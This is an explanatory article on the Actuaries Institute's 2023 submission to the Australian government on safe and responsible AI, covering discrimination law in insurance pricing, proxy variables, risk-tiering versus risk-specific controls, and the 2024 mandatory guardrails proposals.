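# The Actuaries Institute's submission on Safe and Responsible AI in Australia

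## Before July 2023: insurance pricing, discrimination law and the government's discussion paper

The Actuaries Institute is the peak professional body for actuaries in Australia. In July 2023 it replied to a federal discussion paper, *Safe and Responsible AI in Australia*, in which the Department of Industry, Science and Resources (DISR) asked whether the country needed new rules for artificial intelligence. The Institute supported risk-based regulation but objected to the department's draft scheme, which sorted AI systems into a few broad risk levels. Chris Dolman, the actuary who led the response, summarised it that month in Actuaries Digital's *AI Regulation* (2023).

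Actuaries use data and models to price uncertain future events, mainly in insurance and superannuation (Australia's pension funds). The Actuaries Institute told the Australian Human Rights Commission in 2020 that the profession had long considered what part data and models should play in decisions. It had a practical reason to do so, because an insurer must set a price before it knows what a customer will cost. Suppose the average claim is $10,000, and one driver has a 5% chance of making a claim this year while another has a 10% chance. Their expected costs are $500 and $1,000. If the insurer charges both of them $750, a competitor can offer the first driver $600 and leave the insurer with the second, on whom it expects to lose $250. So insurers look for differences between customers and charge for them, and some of those differences are related to age, sex or disability.

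A shop can usually obey a rule against discrimination by ignoring who the customer is, but an insurer can only partly do this. Insurance therefore faced the question of algorithmic discrimination early, and more data has made the question more pressing. The Actuaries Institute's *Socially responsible insurance in the age of AI*, which describes a research project that Dolman helped to lead, reports that finer pricing has made cover hard to afford for some groups. There also appear to be limits to the prices that society will accept for people at very high risk.

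### Direct and indirect discrimination

Four federal statutes matter here: the Age, Disability, Racial and Sex Discrimination Acts. Each protects certain personal characteristics, known as protected attributes. The fullest account of how they bear on insurers is the Australian Human Rights Commission's *Artificial intelligence and discrimination in insurance pricing and underwriting* (2022), which the Institute helped to prepare. (Underwriting is the decision whether to insure someone, and on what terms.)

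An insurer discriminates directly when it treats a customer less favourably because of a protected attribute than it would treat someone without that attribute in much the same circumstances. Refusing cover because of a disability is a clear example. The customer does not have to prove that the insurer intended to discriminate. If the insurer had several reasons, the attribute only needs to be one of them.

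Indirect discrimination occurs when a requirement that applies to everyone disadvantages people with a protected attribute and is not reasonable in the circumstances. The Commission gives the example of an insurer that accepts only a driver's licence as proof of identity, although it could easily accept another document. This excludes people whose disability prevents them from driving.

A pricing model can discriminate indirectly without anyone noticing. Its developers may delete race or sex from the data, but the remaining variables, such as address or occupation, often contain much of the same information. Statisticians call these variables proxies.

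An illustration, with invented figures, shows the size of the effect. An insurer prices home cover by postcode alone and charges $1,200 in postcode X and $800 in postcode Y. Of the people in group A, who share a protected attribute, 80% live in X and 20% in Y. For everyone else, group B, the shares are reversed. The average premiums are then:

- group A: 0.8 × $1,200 + 0.2 × $800 = $1,120
- group B: 0.2 × $1,200 + 0.8 × $800 = $880

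Group A pays $240 more on average, although the insurer has never asked customers which group they belong to. The whole gap comes from where people live, since neighbours pay the same price whatever their group.

The gap alone does not make the pricing unlawful. A court would first have to identify the requirement with some precision, perhaps that a customer must live in postcode Y to get the lower premium. Under the Racial and Disability Discrimination Acts, it would also ask whether the complainant fails to meet or cannot meet that requirement. It would then consider whether the evidence shows disadvantage and, finally, whether the requirement is reasonable. Judges have described reasonableness as a less demanding test than necessity but a more demanding one than convenience, and an insurer can pass it even if a better decision was available.

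If homes in X cost 50% more to insure, because of floods for instance, the insurer has a good argument for charging more. The Commission reached a similar view in a hypothetical case about car insurance, where drivers of expensive cars paid more because their cars cost more to repair. But that conclusion rested partly on the customers' ability to buy a cheaper car. Moving house is much harder, so the argument for pricing by postcode is weaker.

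An insurer that holds no data on group membership also cannot tell whether its postcode factor reflects the effect of location or only stands in for the protected attribute. If the two groups are equal in size and each premium equals the average cost of claims in its postcode, the same figures fit both explanations. Location may drive the cost, with every home in X costing $1,200 and every home in Y costing $800. Or location may make no difference, with members of group A costing about $1,333 each wherever they live and members of group B about $667. The mix of residents would then produce the same averages in X and Y.

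The remedy is for the insurer to include group membership when it fits the model, so that the postcode factor picks up only the effect of location, and then leave group membership out when it sets prices. In the second situation the postcode effect would vanish and everyone would pay $1,000. The Commission calls careful use of this approach best practice in a version of its car case where one group has fewer accidents, though it warns that researchers disagree about techniques. It also accepts that an insurer may have no reasonable way to collect data on group membership, and that a court may take this into account in judging whether the pricing was reasonable.

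### The December 2022 guidance

The Commission and the Institute published their guidance on 1 December 2022 (Actuaries Institute, *Artificial intelligence and anti-discrimination*, 2022). It followed from a 2021 report on human rights and technology, in which the Commission recommended guidelines on how anti-discrimination law applies to decisions made with AI. The Institute offered to collaborate with the Commission, and Dolman led the Institute's side of the work. Some of the federal Acts were decades old, but practitioners had little case law to guide them, and state and territory laws added further duties. In a 2022 survey of Institute members, more than 70% of respondents were at least moderately concerned about breaching the federal Acts when they used AI.

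Three of the four Acts contain an exception for insurers, and the differences between these exceptions matter a great deal to people who build pricing models.

| Act | Exception for insurers | Who must prove reasonableness in an indirect claim |
|---|---|---|
| Age Discrimination Act 2004 | Yes, with data; also without data if none is reasonably obtainable | The insurer |
| Disability Discrimination Act 1992 | The same, plus a defence of unjustifiable hardship | The insurer |
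| Sex Discrimination Act 1984 | For the customer's sex, in the terms of a policy, and only with data | The insurer |
| Racial Discrimination Act 1975 | None | The customer must prove that the requirement is unreasonable |

An insurer that uses data to justify treating customers differently must show that it relied on actuarial or statistical data that was reasonable to rely on, and that the difference in treatment is reasonable. Census statistics, medical studies and up-to-date underwriting manuals may qualify, but figures that are old, incomplete, discredited or drawn from too small a sample may not. The insurer must have had the data and used it when it made the decision, so it cannot rely on data it finds after a complaint. Under the Sex Discrimination Act, a customer can also ask in writing to see the data.

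For age and disability, the insurer must also consider other relevant factors, such as medical opinions, the customer's own circumstances, industry practice and commercial judgement. It may rely on these factors alone only if it has no suitable data and cannot reasonably get any.

The Commission gives the example of a travel insurer whose data indicates that health risks rise with age, but is too sparse to trust above 90. The insurer could charge everyone over 90 a flat rate, continue the upward curve, or choose a different curve that fits the data about as well but produces far higher premiums. The Commission considers the last option the riskiest because the evidence for it is thin and less discriminatory options exist. The flat rate may be the least discriminatory, although a sharp jump at 90 could look unfair to a customer of 91.

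In another case, a life insurer finds that adding occupation to its model changes the estimated effect of sex on mortality, because more men do dangerous jobs. The Commission thinks either model may be defensible. An insurer does not have to use every piece of data it holds, and it can meet the standard of reasonableness without finding the best possible model.

Insurers have much less freedom to set prices by race. An insurer that charges more because of a customer's race probably breaks the law, even if its claims data supports the difference. The Commission advises insurers not to use attributes like race directly in prices. It also advises them to take suitable steps against indirect discrimination, which may include using such an attribute in the underlying model to test for bias or correct it.

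The rest of the advice is mostly about record-keeping and quality control. Insurers should check whether their data represents the population, record the reasons for pricing decisions, and test models before release and monitor them afterwards. They should tell customers why a premium is high and what might lower it. Staff who make the relevant decisions need training in discrimination law. The Commission also suggests that human review of automated decisions may help, but cautions that human reviewers have biases too.

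The guidance does not give insurers legal immunity. Its examples are hypothetical, and the Commission could often say only that conduct was "likely" to be unlawful, because courts had settled so few of the questions. However, the Commission thinks a court might count compliance with the guidance in an insurer's favour.

### The April 2022 response

Eight months before the guidance appeared, the Institute had responded to a broader federal inquiry. A taskforce on digital technology wrote the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's issues paper on AI and automated decision-making, *Positioning Australia as a leader in digital economy regulation* (2022). Comments were due by 22 April. The taskforce used "automated decision making" for anything from a simple formula that checks eligibility to a model that learns from data. It asked how to clarify existing law and remove overlaps, where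 new rules might be necessary, and how to keep regulation neutral between technologies.

The Actuaries Institute lists its reply among its contributions on AI. When Dolman argued in 2023 that regulation should concentrate on outcomes, he added that the Institute had already made this point, and cited a submission from 2022.

Outcomes-focused regulation sets rules about the result of a decision, whatever technology produced it. The four Discrimination Acts work this way, so a premium that breaches them is unlawful whether it was calculated by a neural network or by a clerk with a printed table. A law about AI, by contrast, must define AI, which can be awkward in insurance. The Commission observed that a broad definition covers many techniques insurers have used for years. The life insurer in its example uses a generalised linear model, a common statistical method that predicts the cost of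 claims from past claims and policies.

Rules about outcomes also have a weakness, however, because someone has to notice the outcome. The Commission warned that discrimination can be harder to detect when AI informs a decision, particularly if nobody can explain how the system reached its result. A customer in postcode X sees only one premium, so they cannot calculate the $240 gap.

### The June 2023 discussion paper

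DISR released *Safe and Responsible AI in Australia* on 1 June 2023. It contained 20 questions, with replies due on 26 July, according to *Mind the Gap*, a briefing by the law firm Cornwalls. The Australian Government's *Safe and Responsible AI in Australia Consultation, Interim Response* gives 4 August as the end of the consultation. In his launch statement, *Safe and responsible AI*, Ed Husic, the Minister for Industry and Science, accepted that Australia already had some safeguards and thought it right to consider whether they were fit for purpose.

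The department defined AI as "an engineered system that generates predictive outputs", such as forecasts, recommendations or decisions, for objectives that people have set and "without explicit programming". Bright Law's *AI Regulation in Australia Discussion Paper* quotes the definition in full. On a plain reading, it would cover the life insurer's linear model, which forecasts costs from patterns in past claims, but probably not a table of premiums that an underwriter wrote by hand, even if both gave a customer the same price.

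The department used "governance" broadly in the paper, to include standards, voluntary principles and business practices as well as legislation. It did not cover national security, intellectual property, purely military uses or the effects of AI on jobs. It outlined the general and sector-specific laws that already applied to AI without analysing them in depth, since its purpose was to find gaps. Dolman welcomed this overview as a corrective to the popular idea that AI was unregulated, but noted that practitioners often lacked guidance on how to apply the laws. The department cited the Institute's work with the Commission as an example of collaboration between regulators and other bodies.

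Its survey of other countries found no agreed model. According to Dolman, the European Union was pursuing one broad law for AI. The United Kingdom favoured having a central body of experts support its primary regulators, which already supervise particular sectors or laws. Australia's equivalents in finance include APRA, which supervises the financial soundness of banks and insurers, and ASIC, which regulates the conduct of financial firms. The United States had a mixture of state and federal initiatives, and China wrote separate rules for different forms of AI.

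The choice mattered commercially. iTnews' *Gov starts to consider Australian AI regulation* quotes the department describing Australia as "a relatively small, open economy" that depends on AI systems from abroad, and concluding that its rules should harmonise with those used elsewhere. The department also wanted to protect people from high-risk uses of AI while giving businesses enough certainty to invest, two aims that Gizmodo Australia's *Your 5-Minute Explainer on the Challenges (and Solutions)* (2023) highlighted.

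After this survey, the department proposed a draft risk-tiering framework of its own, which divided AI systems into low, medium and high risk and set duties for each level. Corrs Chambers Westgarth's *Calculated risk* (2023), another law firm's commentary, traced the framework to the EU model, while Dolman saw a blend of European and Canadian ideas. Many of the 20 questions concerned this draft. Under such a scheme, an insurer's postcode model would be subject to the standard duties for its risk level, whether the main danger was a discriminatory price or a leak of customers' data.

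## The July 2023 submission and its four recommendations

The Institute dated its submission 25 July 2023, a day before the first deadline. Dolman led a large group of volunteers who contributed ideas, helped with drafting or reviewed the text. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources received 510 submissions and published 448 of them, according to its *Published responses*.

Dolman and Yang's *Driven by Data*, a podcast profile, lists Dolman as Director, Data and Algorithmic Ethics at the insurer IAG. The profile is undated, so it does not show who employed him in July 2023. It also lists him as a Fellow of the Gradient Institute, a nonprofit that researches and audits AI systems. He also contributed to the Gradient Institute's submission, so its agreement with the actuaries is not independent support.

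Dolman's summary in Actuaries Digital gives the four recommendations with short reasons for each. The Actuaries Institute's *Response to Select Committee on Adopting Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2024), submitted to a Senate inquiry in May 2024, restates much of the case and is the main source for the longer arguments.

### Outcomes rather than technology

The first recommendation is that regulation should focus on outcomes wherever possible, so that it lasts. Dolman expected rules about AI to overlap with existing rules for particular sectors. He also thought that any definition of such a new technology would contain loopholes that would grow. The Actuaries Institute's *Consultation on mandatory guardrails for safe and responsible AI* (2024), a reply to a later government proposal, shows that the Institute had also objected in 2023 to custom-made definitions of AI, which it found too narrow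 or confusing.

In its Senate submission, the Institute made three arguments against AI-specific law. One is that such a law may conflict with existing rules. Australia has broad, principles-based regulation in many high-stakes areas, and it often covers both human and automated decisions. For example, if Parliament barred developers from including race or disability in the data for an AI model, an insurer could no longer run the bias test that the Human Rights Commission's guidance suggests.

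The Institute also objected that an AI law could treat identical outcomes differently. For example, two lenders might reject the same applicant for the same reason, one using a model and the other using a loan officer who follows a checklist. If only the first lender owes the applicant an explanation, it can avoid that duty by giving the decision to an officer. The Institute called this illogical and warned that firms could exploit it.

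The remaining argument is that when a system mixes human and AI decisions, separate rules for each part would be hard to follow or enforce. For example, a model may score an insurance claim, a member of staff may approve it and ordinary software may then pay it. The Institute had raised this problem in 2023, particularly for processes where AI plays only a very small part.

Robodebt, the federal scheme that used automation to recover supposed debts from welfare recipients, is an example of a mixed system. In *Safe and responsible AI in Australia*, the submission of the Human Technology Institute at the University of Technology Sydney (UTS), Davis, Farthing and Santow (2023) argued that many of Robodebt's failures arose where the technical and human parts met. The Actuaries Institute later pointed out that automation as simple as Robodebt's would not count as AI. An AI law would therefore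 not have covered one of the country's best-known failures of automated government.

These arguments are strong when AI and human decisions carry the same risks, but the risks often differ. A biased model can make the same mistake with every loan applicant in the country, while a biased loan officer affects only the applicants they see. The model's mistake may also be harder to find. A legislator could reasonably ask for more testing of the model, even if any single refusal looks the same whether the model or the officer made it.

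The Actuaries Institute accepted part of this point in 2024. It said existing law might not be enough, even with better guidance, for uses such as facial recognition, which lets police and companies watch the public on a scale that was previously impractical. The Institute still wanted any new law to be technology-neutral where possible, and wanted technology-specific rules to supplement rules about outcomes.

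### Controls matched to risks

Dolman described the second recommendation as the core of the submission. It has four parts. Regulation should start from a taxonomy of the risks that AI may create or worsen, and draw on a menu of controls that regulators could impose. The reduction in risk must justify the cost of each control. Regulators should also choose controls to suit the risks in each situation, rather than apply one set to a whole category of systems.

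The taxonomy would have to cover a wide range of harms. According to the Senate submission, the 2023 text divided them into two broad categories. The first is harm to individuals, who may be injured, misled, discriminated against or treated unfairly. Existing regulation often covers these harms. The second is harm across society, such as the effects of widespread disinformation on shared knowledge and democracy, the loss of certain kinds of work, and existential threats.

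The Institute thought that no single framework could cover both categories, and that the risks even within one category were too varied for a single response. Its proposals for individual harm are much more developed than those for harm to society. For the latter, it recommended in 2024 that people learn from school onwards what AI is and, in simple terms, how it works, so that they can recognise and challenge irresponsible uses. This might help against disinformation, but it is a modest response to an existential threat.

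Dolman objected that the department's tiers were blunt and vague, and would therefore lead to too little intervention in some situations and wasted effort in others. In the Gradient Institute's submission, *Safe and Responsible AI in Australia*, McCalman, Caetano and colleagues (2023) explained in more detail how this happens. Under tiering, someone first assigns a system to a tier by assessing it against broad descriptions of its impact, then applies that tier's preset list of general controls.

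The first step discards information, because a single risk level cannot show that a system is likely to discriminate unfairly but unlikely to spread misinformation. The second step is sound only if a control that suits one system also suits the others in its tier, but whether a control works depends on the application and the particular risk.

### An invented example: two systems at one insurer

Suppose an insurer uses both the AI postcode model described earlier, which charges $1,200 in postcode X and $800 in postcode Y, and an AI chatbot that answers customers' questions about their cover. A regulator puts both in the middle tier, because an unaffordable premium and a wrong answer about flood cover can each do serious damage. That tier requires the insurer to tell customers that AI is involved, let a person review the outputs, test for accuracy, and keep records.

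None of these duties would require the insurer to look for the $240 gap between the two groups of customers. The notice leaves the premium unchanged. A reviewer who checks a $1,200 quote finds that the customer does live in postcode X. The model passes its accuracy test if each premium matches the average cost of claims in the customer's postcode. Good records would help an investigator only after someone suspected a problem.

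The duties suit the chatbot a little better, since customers benefit from accurate answers and from knowing they are talking to a machine. But having a person review every answer would remove most of the reason for having a chatbot. None of the duties specifically addresses the danger that the chatbot will show one customer another customer's claims history.

Under the Institute's method, the regulator would work through the risks one at a time. A short version of the result might look like this:

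| Risk | Pricing model | Chatbot | Controls from the menu |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect discrimination | High | Low | Compare average premiums by group; refit the model with group membership included |
| Misleading advice about cover | Low | High | Test answers against the policy wording; send difficult questions to staff |
| Leak of customers' data | Low | High | Limit the records the system can open; try to extract data from it before release |

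The pricing team now has to look for the gap and the chatbot team has to protect customers' records, but neither has to run checks designed for the other's system.

Each control must also pass the cost test, meaning it should prevent more expected harm than it costs. Suppose the chatbot has 200,000 conversations a year and gives a seriously wrong answer in one of every 1,000, at an average loss to the customer of $500. Those 200 errors cause $100,000 of harm. If staff checked every conversation at $3 each and caught 80% of the errors, they would prevent $80,000 of harm at a cost of $600,000, so the control fails the test.

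Now suppose the insurer sends staff only the difficult questions about claims. These account for 5% of conversations but 150 of the 200 errors. Checking them costs $30,000 and, at the same 80% success rate, prevents $60,000 of harm, so this control passes.

The cost test is much less helpful for the pricing model. If postcode is only a stand-in for group membership, a corrected model would charge everyone $1,000. Members of group A would save $120 each on average, and members of group B would pay $120 more. If the groups are the same size, the gains and losses cancel out. A regulator who only adds up dollars would find no benefit to justify the cost of the check, even though the check uncovered the kind of harm that discrimination law exists to prevent. Someone still has to decide how much removing that harm is worth.

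The method also covers only the risks on its list. A taxonomy written in early 2022 might have omitted the risk of people using cleverly worded requests to get private data out of a chatbot, and then nobody would have chosen a control against it. A tier can impose a general duty to keep records on every system in it, which is of some use even against dangers nobody foresaw.

### Guidance first, and experts to help write it

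The third recommendation is to prioritise guidance on existing law over new law wherever a relevant law already exists. Dolman thought existing rules might already be able to manage many of the risks. In May 2024 the Actuaries Institute set out how this could work. The federal government would instruct all relevant federal regulators to review their rules with AI in mind and issue guidance where the rules were unclear.

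The Institute preferred guidance to changing the rules or waiting for the courts to decide cases. Regulators can write guidance fairly quickly, and they can use it to discuss hypothetical situations as well as real ones and to agree on terms across jurisdictions. The Institute's model was its 2022 guidance with the Human Rights Commission, which had been quick and cheap to produce although the legal questions had been open for decades.

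However, guidance cannot create a remedy where the law has none. ADM+S, a research centre on automated decision-making, raised the lack of a remedy for some harms caused by AI, according to HSF Kramer (2023), a law firm that surveyed a sample of the submissions. Davis and colleagues complained that government and industry had relied too heavily on self-regulation, such as ethical guidance, with little effect on behaviour. Their complaint does not quite apply to the Institute's proposal, because guidance on the Discrimination Acts explains duties that a court can enforce, though an insurer that expects no enforcement has little reason to read it.

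Good guidance also needs authors who understand both AI and regulation, and Dolman noted that such people were scarce. The fourth recommendation was therefore a central expert body with adequate funding and three functions:

- It would carry out the risk analysis that the taxonomy and menu require.
- It would lend its expertise to primary regulators when they reformed their rules or wrote guidance.
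- It would look ahead for new risks, a task known as horizon scanning, so that regulators could act before harm became common.

In 2024 the Institute added that one central body would probably cost less than having each regulator recruit and keep its own specialists. The Actuaries Institute's *Treasury Review of AI and the Australian Consumer Law* (2024) gives "harmony" as the theme that joins the third and fourth recommendations, meaning that departments and jurisdictions should align their rules so that practitioners and consumers do not face conflicting ones.

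None of the three functions includes a power to make or enforce rules. Primary regulators would keep those powers, so any weaknesses in how they use them would remain.

### How other submissions compare

HSF Kramer found general support in its sample for a risk-based approach, including from Google, Amazon Web Services and OpenAI, but submissions differed considerably on what that meant. The software company Atlassian suggested a "traffic-light" classification, which is close to tiering. National Australia Bank wanted to harmonise existing laws and add AI rules only where a material risk remained, which is closer to the Institute's position. HSF Kramer listed the Gradient Institute as a critic of the risk-based approach. McCalman and colleagues objected to preset tiers, but they too wanted regulation to start from a careful examination of risk.

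The Gradient Institute agreed almost completely with the actuaries on most uses of AI. It recommended outcomes-focused rules, guidance on existing law and an expert body to help regulators, and referred readers to the Actuaries Institute's submission for the detailed argument. Dolman's co-authors on the Gradient Institute's submission included Tiberio Caetano and Kimberlee Weatherall. The Actuaries Institute reported that they were leading a research project on insurance with him.

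But McCalman and colleagues spent most of their submission on a danger they thought this approach could not control. They distinguished the risks of using AI in a particular application from those that arise when a developer builds it. A narrow system carries only the first kind. For example, a bank's fraud detector can wrongly block a customer's card, but it cannot recommend a dangerous diet.

Frontier models, which are general models capable enough to threaten public safety, are different because training with more computing power produces abilities that nobody designed or predicted. Some of these may be dangerous, such as the ability to help someone make chemical weapons. Tests before release may miss them, and a user's request might later bring one out. The Gradient Institute concluded that regulators had to act during development, and that developers should have to show that a model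 was safe before releasing it, as drug makers do. It wanted Australia to help write global safety standards, with national systems to verify and enforce them.

This is a serious challenge to the first recommendation. Compensation under a rule about outcomes can help someone who paid too much for insurance, but it is of little use after a pandemic. The danger could be included in a taxonomy and tests before release could be added to a menu, but the law would still have to specify which models need the tests, which means defining a technology. McCalman and colleagues admitted that the boundary of "frontier" was unclear and left it to the proposed standards.

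The difference widened when the Gradient Institute (2025), responding to a Productivity Commission report, argued that conventional regulatory principles suit some forms of AI but fail for advanced systems, whose abilities develop in uncertain ways.

The Human Technology Institute started from a position close to the actuaries'. Davis and colleagues recommended technology-neutral law by default. They wanted the government to first find out how existing laws apply, then fill most gaps with neutral laws, then fix poor enforcement, and turn to technology-specific law only where neutral law is inadequate.

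They were more willing to make exceptions, though. They thought facial recognition clearly called for a specific statute, whereas the Actuaries Institute hoped to cover it with neutral rules if possible. Their model law would require an impact assessment for every use of the technology and prohibit uses assessed as high-risk, with some exceptions for research, policing and national security. Low-risk uses, such as logging in to a personal account, could continue.

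The UTS submission also proposed an AI Commissioner, whose work would overlap heavily with that of the Institute's expert body. The Commissioner would advise government and regulators and watch for emerging risks, but would also advise businesses and pay particular attention to people who were already disadvantaged. The Human Rights Commission had recommended an almost identical office in 2021, and the UTS submission acknowledged that two of its authors had been responsible for that recommendation.

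Most of their proposed Australian AI Act could operate alongside the Institute's recommendations, so the two disagree less than they appear to. They did not want one statute to contain every duty that applies to AI, and they advised against copying the text or structure of the EU's draft. Their Act would establish the Commissioner, define key terms, amend other laws and let the minister make further rules. The Act would conflict with the Institute's recommendations if the minister used that power to impose duties on companies that use AI but not on competitors that make the same decisions without it.

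### Cost and discretion

The Institute's method would almost certainly take more work than tiering. A company with 40 AI systems has to make 40 classifications under tiering, but with a taxonomy of ten risks it has to make up to 400 assessments and then consider which controls to use. Many assessments would take only minutes, because a sales forecast, for example, is unlikely to injure anyone. The expert body could also analyse a whole class of systems at once, such as models for pricing home insurance. Companies would save money by avoiding controls that do nothing useful. Dolman's summary contains no estimate of the extra work or the savings.

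According to Davis and colleagues, New South Wales sent government AI projects worth more than $5 million to an outside review committee and let agencies assess smaller ones themselves. That rule is quick and simple to apply, but it can send a harmless $6 million project to the committee while a dangerous $1 million project is assessed only by its own agency.

More assessments also give more discretion to regulators and to the companies that supply them with information. ADM+S asked who would classify AI systems, because some parties have a reason to understate the risk. A company could do this under either method. A taxonomy would give it more opportunities, but would also make each claim easier to check. For example, an outsider with the right data can test the claim that a pricing model does not disadvantage disabled customers, but the claim that the model is "medium risk" is much harder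 to test.

The checking takes staff, and ADM+S's *Submission in response to the Discussion Paper on Safe and Responsible AI* (2023) refers to "under-resourced and over-worked regulators". An expert body could help them choose controls, but someone would still have to visit companies and enforce the rules.

In October 2024, the Actuaries Institute argued that estimates of rare but severe events are generally too unreliable to decide whether a company has crossed a regulatory threshold. This is another reason for caution, because its own cost test would need similar estimates whenever the harm was rare and severe. An insurer can count its chatbot's mistakes and work out what they cost customers, but nobody has comparable data on the catastrophes that worried the Gradient Institute. A regulator would have to choose controls for those mostly by judgement.

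## 2024: the proposed mandatory guardrails and the Institute's reply

On 17 January 2024 the Australian Government published an interim response to the 2023 submissions. It listed a well-defined "menu" of risk-management options among the benefits that submitters saw in risk-based regulation, in almost the same words as the Institute's second recommendation. It also noted the complaint that sorting risks into categories is reductive. But it differed from the Institute in concluding that existing laws do not adequately prevent harm from AI before it happens, and that the technology's speed and scale might require rules specific to AI.

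*Ex ante* rules require precautions in advance, and *ex post* rules attach consequences to harm after it occurs. The four Discrimination Acts are mostly ex post, because a customer in postcode X has nothing to complain about until the insurer quotes a price. The government promised to consult on ex ante safeguards for high-risk uses and to leave low-risk uses "largely unimpeded". Industry groups had mostly wanted the government to strengthen existing laws, while consumer and academic groups were more likely to want new ones.

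It also appointed a temporary expert group, which led development of the safeguards, according to ADM+S's *Australian Government proposes 'Mandatory Guardrails' for High-Risk AI* (2024). The members included Bill Simpson-Young of the Gradient Institute and Kimberlee Weatherall, who had written that organisation's 2023 submission with Dolman and others. At least one critic of preset tiers therefore helped develop what replaced them.

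### The September 2024 proposals paper

The department set out its plan in the *Proposals paper for introducing mandatory guardrails for AI in high-risk settings* (2024) and took comments from 5 September to 4 October. The lawyers Ornelas, Gordon and Mellis (2024) report in *Taking responsibility* that the department had published 275 submissions by 17 October.

The department argued that AI differs from other software because it can act without human intervention, learn from data, make decisions at great speed and scale, and produce results that nobody can fully explain. It also argued that existing laws mostly place duties on the company that uses a model and seldom on the company that built it.

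Under the proposal, an organisation would consider six principles when it decided whether its use of AI was high-risk:

- (a) unjustified harm to an individual's human rights
- (b) harm to an individual's physical or mental health or safety
- (c) adverse legal effects, defamation or similarly significant effects on an individual
- (d) harm to groups, or to the collective rights of cultural groups
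- (e) harm to the wider economy, society, environment or rule of law
- (f) the severity and extent of the harms in (a) to (e)

Software that decides whether a job applicant is suitable would be high-risk. Software that fills in payroll forms from attendance records probably would not.

The department also asked whether Australia should list high-risk uses, as the European Union does and Canada planned to. The choice could determine whether the guardrails covered an insurer's postcode model. The EU's list includes pricing for life and health insurance but not home insurance, while Canada's draft covered any AI that determines the type or cost of a service to an individual.

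The department proposed to treat general-purpose AI (GPAI) separately and apply the guardrails to every GPAI model, whatever its use, because it might be too late to prevent a particular harm by the time anyone could foresee it.

Organisations that develop or deploy high-risk AI would have to:

1. publish an accountability process that says who is responsible for what
2. run a process to identify and reduce risks
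3. secure their systems and manage the quality and origin of their data
4. test systems before release and monitor them afterwards
5. make sure that people can oversee a system and intervene
6. tell people when AI informs a decision about them, when they are dealing with AI, and when AI has generated content
7. give people a way to challenge how a system is used or what it decides
8. share information with other organisations in the AI supply chain
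9. keep records that outsiders can check
10. assess and certify their own compliance, or have someone else do it

The department offered three ways to put these duties into law. First, Parliament could amend existing laws one sector at a time, which would cause the least disruption. But regulators might adopt different versions of the guardrails, and could impose duties before release only where their own laws already allowed it. Second, a framework Act could set out common definitions and duties that took effect when other laws referred to them. This would be more consistent, but existing regulators would still enforce the duties with their existing powers. The third and most centralised option was a single AI Act that could apply directly to developers and would be enforced by an independent regulator. The department acknowledged that such an Act might duplicate existing duties, and suggested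 exempting sectors whose laws were already adequate.

### Gaps, waste and confusion

The Actuaries Institute replied on 2 October and credited the department with adopting the OECD's definition of AI in place of its own, describing the dimensions of risk more clearly, and making its controls more specific than those in the 2023 draft. But the Institute repeated all four of its 2023 recommendations and objected to much of the detail.

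The Institute first raised harms that the principles might miss. Principle (c) deals mainly with access to services, but an insurer that prices flood cover with AI can harm some households without refusing them, by quoting a price they cannot pay or offering cover on special terms. The Institute could not tell whether principles (d) and (e) covered these cases. It suggested a principle (g) for economic and financial risks, including effects on access to finance and on the price or nature of essential services. It also asked for a clear threshold, since many economic effects are small.

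This gap may not matter for the postcode model, because the $240 difference between the two groups could be indirect discrimination, which falls under principle (a). A $6,000 flood premium that reflects the true risk and disadvantages no protected group is a harder case, because the household may still go without cover even though the insurer has not discriminated against anyone.

The Institute also proposed adding a principle (h) to cover cybersecurity, privacy and data protection. Applications built on large language models are open to new kinds of attack, and a marketing system can infer a customer's health from their purchases. The Institute warned that without the new principle, a system with serious security weaknesses could count as low-risk.

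The Office of the Australian Information Commissioner (OAIC), which regulates privacy, was less worried because it thought an approach based on human rights would already make organisations consider privacy. This addresses much of the Institute's complaint about privacy but not its complaint about cybersecurity. Guardrail 3 requires security measures, but only for systems already classed as high-risk on other grounds.

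The Institute used "waste" for the opposite problem, where the rules catch systems that pose little danger. The department's definition of GPAI covered any model that could serve several purposes, either as built or after someone adapted it. A retailer's sales forecasting model fits that definition because it can help restock shelves, plan promotions and choose products. The department probably did not intend this, since it separately defined "narrow AI" as systems that must be redesigned to solve a broader range of problems. But a retailer's lawyer would have to advise on the definition as written. The Reserve Bank of Australia's *Response to the Proposal Paper for Introducing Mandatory Guardrails for AI* made no recommendations but also sought clarity about how the department defined high-risk AI.

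The Institute's alternative definition would cover only models intended for people outside the developer to use or adapt for a wide range of purposes, which may include high-risk ones. A company that kept a model to itself would assess each use separately. This removes the sales forecast from the definition, but it would also exclude a very powerful model that a laboratory used only internally. In 2023, the Gradient Institute had worried mainly about dangerous abilities that appear during development, before anyone outside has access.

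"Confusion" referred mainly to principle (f). If every system that could cause one of the harms in (a) to (e) were high-risk, principle (f) would be unnecessary. So there must be a level of severity below which the guardrails do not apply, but the department did not specify it. The Institute added that (a) to (e) describe kinds of impact more than risks. It is fairly easy to see that a system could affect someone's health, but much harder to say how likely that is or how many people it would affect.

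In a hypothetical case, a fault in a claims model would wrongly leave 10,000 customers without cover. One actuary estimates the chance of the fault at one in 1,000 a year, or an average of 10 customers harmed annually. Another estimates it at one in 50, or an average of 200. With no history of such faults, both estimates may be reasonable, and the department's text includes no figure to compare them with.

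The department's guidance on severity also said that organisations could consider how well their existing precautions work. An insurer with excellent controls might therefore fall below the threshold and no longer have any duty under the guardrails to keep those controls.

### Would the same duties suit human decisions?

The Institute then applied two tests to the guardrails. It first asked whether each duty made sense only for AI, and concluded that nine of the ten would also suit high-stakes decisions made by people. For example, a lender can test the rules it gives its loan officers and monitor their decisions in aggregate, and a manager can review a junior colleague's assessment of a risky application. Many sectors already have dispute schemes, and good records help whenever someone contests a decision. The exception was guardrail 8, on sharing information along the AI supply chain, which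 has no obvious equivalent in human decision-making.

The Institute concluded that if the government wanted these protections across the economy, it should apply them to all high-stakes decisions. It warned that placing the extra duties only on AI would discourage innovation.

The test shows that most of the guardrails are ordinary good management, but it is less successful as an argument against imposing them on AI first. Where human decisions already come with review, records and a complaints process, as the Institute said they often do, the guardrails would mainly bring AI up to the same standard. Extending guardrail 10 to every high-stakes human decision would mean certifying the procedures of many hospitals, courts and banks. Few governments would attempt that, so a legislator who accepts the Institute's reasoning may well end up protecting nobody.

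### Five past harms

In its second test, the Institute considered whether each guardrail would have prevented five cases of harm that the department had described.

| Past harm | Protection | Some of the Institute's reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Software for screening résumés discriminated by sex or ethnicity | Modest | Better data and testing would help, but subtle bias could survive |
| Facial recognition misidentified people with darker skin | Limited | Systems often come from overseas, and a challenge comes after the arrest |
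| Content moderation suppressed legitimate images of women | Limited | There are too many decisions for people to review |
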